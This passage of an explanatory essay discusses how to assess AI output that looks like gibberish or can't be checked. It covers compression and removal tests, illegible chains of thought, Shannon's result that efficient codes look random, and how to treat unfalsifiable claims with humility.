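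Agreement between models is more reliable in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems but on 6 of 198 science questions. On one of these, all four gave the energy needed to form a compound as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. The models all used the same convention, so comparing their answers couldn't reveal the discrepancy with the key.

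### Compression and removal

David Manheim imagined a superintelligence writing music that sounds like static to people but is full of brilliant structure. Gwern replied that people could detect the structure without hearing it. They could test whether other AI systems or algorithms can predict or compress the static. They could also remove a pattern from a system's input and see whether the system does worse, as researchers have done with features in photographs that people can't see.

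A compression program shortens a file by exploiting its regularities. It can replace a thousand repetitions of "ab" with a short instruction, but it can do little with the results of a thousand coin tosses, because each string needs its own compressed file and there are far fewer short files than long ones. A program chosen in advance can shorten fewer than one in a million strings of a given length by 21 bits or more. If the static shrinks by that much, luck is about as poor an explanation as it is when someone passes 20 rounds of the ball test.

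Compression can help distinguish structured output from random output, but it can't establish whether the output is true. Output that contains no hidden knowledge is seldom random. An invented court case compresses about as well as a real one, and the output of a faulty model that repeats the same word forever compresses better than either. One language model can also predict much of what a similar model writes, whether or not it is true.

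A better test is whether the output helps to compress something else. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town and nobody can predict which. Recording a year's weather, wet or dry, takes 365 bits. If an unreadable formula predicts 80 per cent of the days correctly, we only have to record which predictions were wrong, which takes about 264 bits. If someone wrote the formula before the year began, the 101 bits saved are strong evidence that it contains information about the weather. If someone wrote it afterwards, we have to add its length to the 264 bits, because the formula might simply contain the record.

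How far a string can be compressed also depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could invent a language in which "dhcmrlchtdj", the string from Borges's Library of Babel, is a common word, and then compress it to almost nothing. But Aaronson cites a theorem showing that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. That amount can be decisive for an 11-letter string but is negligible for a long enough text.

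Gwern's removal test seems well suited to garbled reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. If deleting the nonsense made the answers worse, that would suggest the nonsense was useful. But text can help without being valid, as the records of the wrong maze did in the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues.

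Further results from that experiment support this. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further by rewarding correct solutions, the models solved more mazes, but their records did not consistently become more valid. The length of a record also had little to do with how much computation the maze required.

A fair version of the test would replace the garbled text as well as delete it. Researchers could substitute a row of dots of the same length, or garbled text from a different problem. If the answers are good only with the original, its content probably matters. Even then, the text might help that model's calculations without expressing a truth about the world. The test can also miss useful text, because removing it will change nothing if the model has the same information elsewhere.

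### Why an efficient message looks like noise

Compression tests can also misclassify useful output as gibberish, because a string that no program can shorten may be full of information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s that a message encoded as efficiently as possible looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, rain a quarter of the time, and fog and snow an eighth of the time each. Codes of equal length would take two binary digits per report. A more efficient code uses 0 for sun, 10 for rain, 110 for fog and 111 for snow, which takes 1.75 digits on average. If each day's weather is independent of the last, every digit in the stream is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. To anyone without the code, the stream looks like a series of coin tosses. If it still had a pattern, a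 better code could use that to shorten the message.

In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore extend this result to light and radio. They calculate that the transmission carrying the most information for a given amount of energy has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the glow of a hot object such as a star. They describe this as a thought experiment that sets an upper limit without showing how to reach it.

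Output that looks like gibberish may be a message from an advanced mind, but its appearance is no evidence that it is. An efficient message almost always looks like random noise. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability that the output is a message stays about the same.

The result also doesn't describe AI slop, which is long-winded and uses ordinary words and grammar. An efficient code would have removed these regularities.

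Even a real signal from an advanced civilisation would probably stand out. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that the result holds only if the observer doesn't know the code and nothing is lost on the way. Matter between the stars absorbs some frequencies more than others, and an efficient sender would avoid those frequencies. This would leave sharp gaps in the signal's spectrum, whereas the spectra of natural sources fall off gradually.

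Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there isn't one. Some algorithms turn a short secret number, called a seed, into a long stream of digits. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, explains that such a stream is pseudorandom if no observer with limited computing power can tell it from truly random numbers. But someone who has the seed can quickly reproduce the whole stream.

Anyone who believes that some static is a message could show this by supplying the code. The code has to be much shorter than the message, or fixed before the message arrives, because a code as long as the message can turn any static into any sentence of the same length.

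### Claims that no test reaches

A model might claim that a perfect copy of a person would not be the same person, or that a law passed this year will make people happier in 10,000 years. Most people can understand both claims, but no experiment seems able to settle the first, and nobody can wait long enough to check the second. Testing the model on shorter forecasts helps only a little, because Valiant's theorem covers cases like the ones already tested, and predicting next year's election is very different from predicting human happiness in 10,000 years.

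Researchers can look for contradictions even when they don't know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The same check would work on opposite claims about personal identity. But it misses any model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

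The logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s, would have dismissed many such claims. They held that a sentence has factual meaning only if some observation could in principle count for or against it. By that standard, the claim about the perfect copy might be grammatical gibberish. Few philosophers accept this standard today, partly because no observation could count for or against the standard itself.

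Popper thought people could argue rationally even about theories that no observation could refute, by asking what problem a theory is meant to solve and whether it solves that problem better than its rivals. This seems right for the claim about the copy, because readers can examine the reasons for it, but it helps much less with an argument that nobody can follow.

A good explanation can also support claims about the distant future. Astronomers expect the sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. They can't watch this happen, but they have tested the physics on other stars of different ages. Deutsch says an explanation has "reach" when it applies beyond the cases it was made to explain. Aaronson agrees that science needs explanations with reach, but says that nobody has a convincing mathematical account of how people or machines learn them. People can judge an explanation's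 reach only if they can examine the explanation.

It is also reasonable to trust a model that has an excellent record on questions with known answers, if the new questions resemble the old ones. But a model that is superb at mathematics could still be persuasive without being right about metaphysical questions, such as those about personal identity. Developers can train a model to be right about mathematics by checking its proofs. They have no equivalent check for metaphysics, so training there is more likely to reward whatever people find persuasive.

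Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend humility rather than pessimism where scientists can't construct a negative control. They say an output can be worth having as a hypothesis even if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and that some published findings will never be verified. Humility also seems the best attitude to output that nobody can follow or test. Readers have no reason to think such output more likely to be true because it is baffling, but they needn't declare it false either.

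Keeping such output on file as a conjecture takes little effort, and a test may eventually turn up. Democritus and other Greek philosophers proposed that matter consists of atoms, but nobody at the time had a way to find out that they were right. Jean Perrin's experiments persuaded most of the remaining sceptics more than 2,000 years later, in the early twentieth century.
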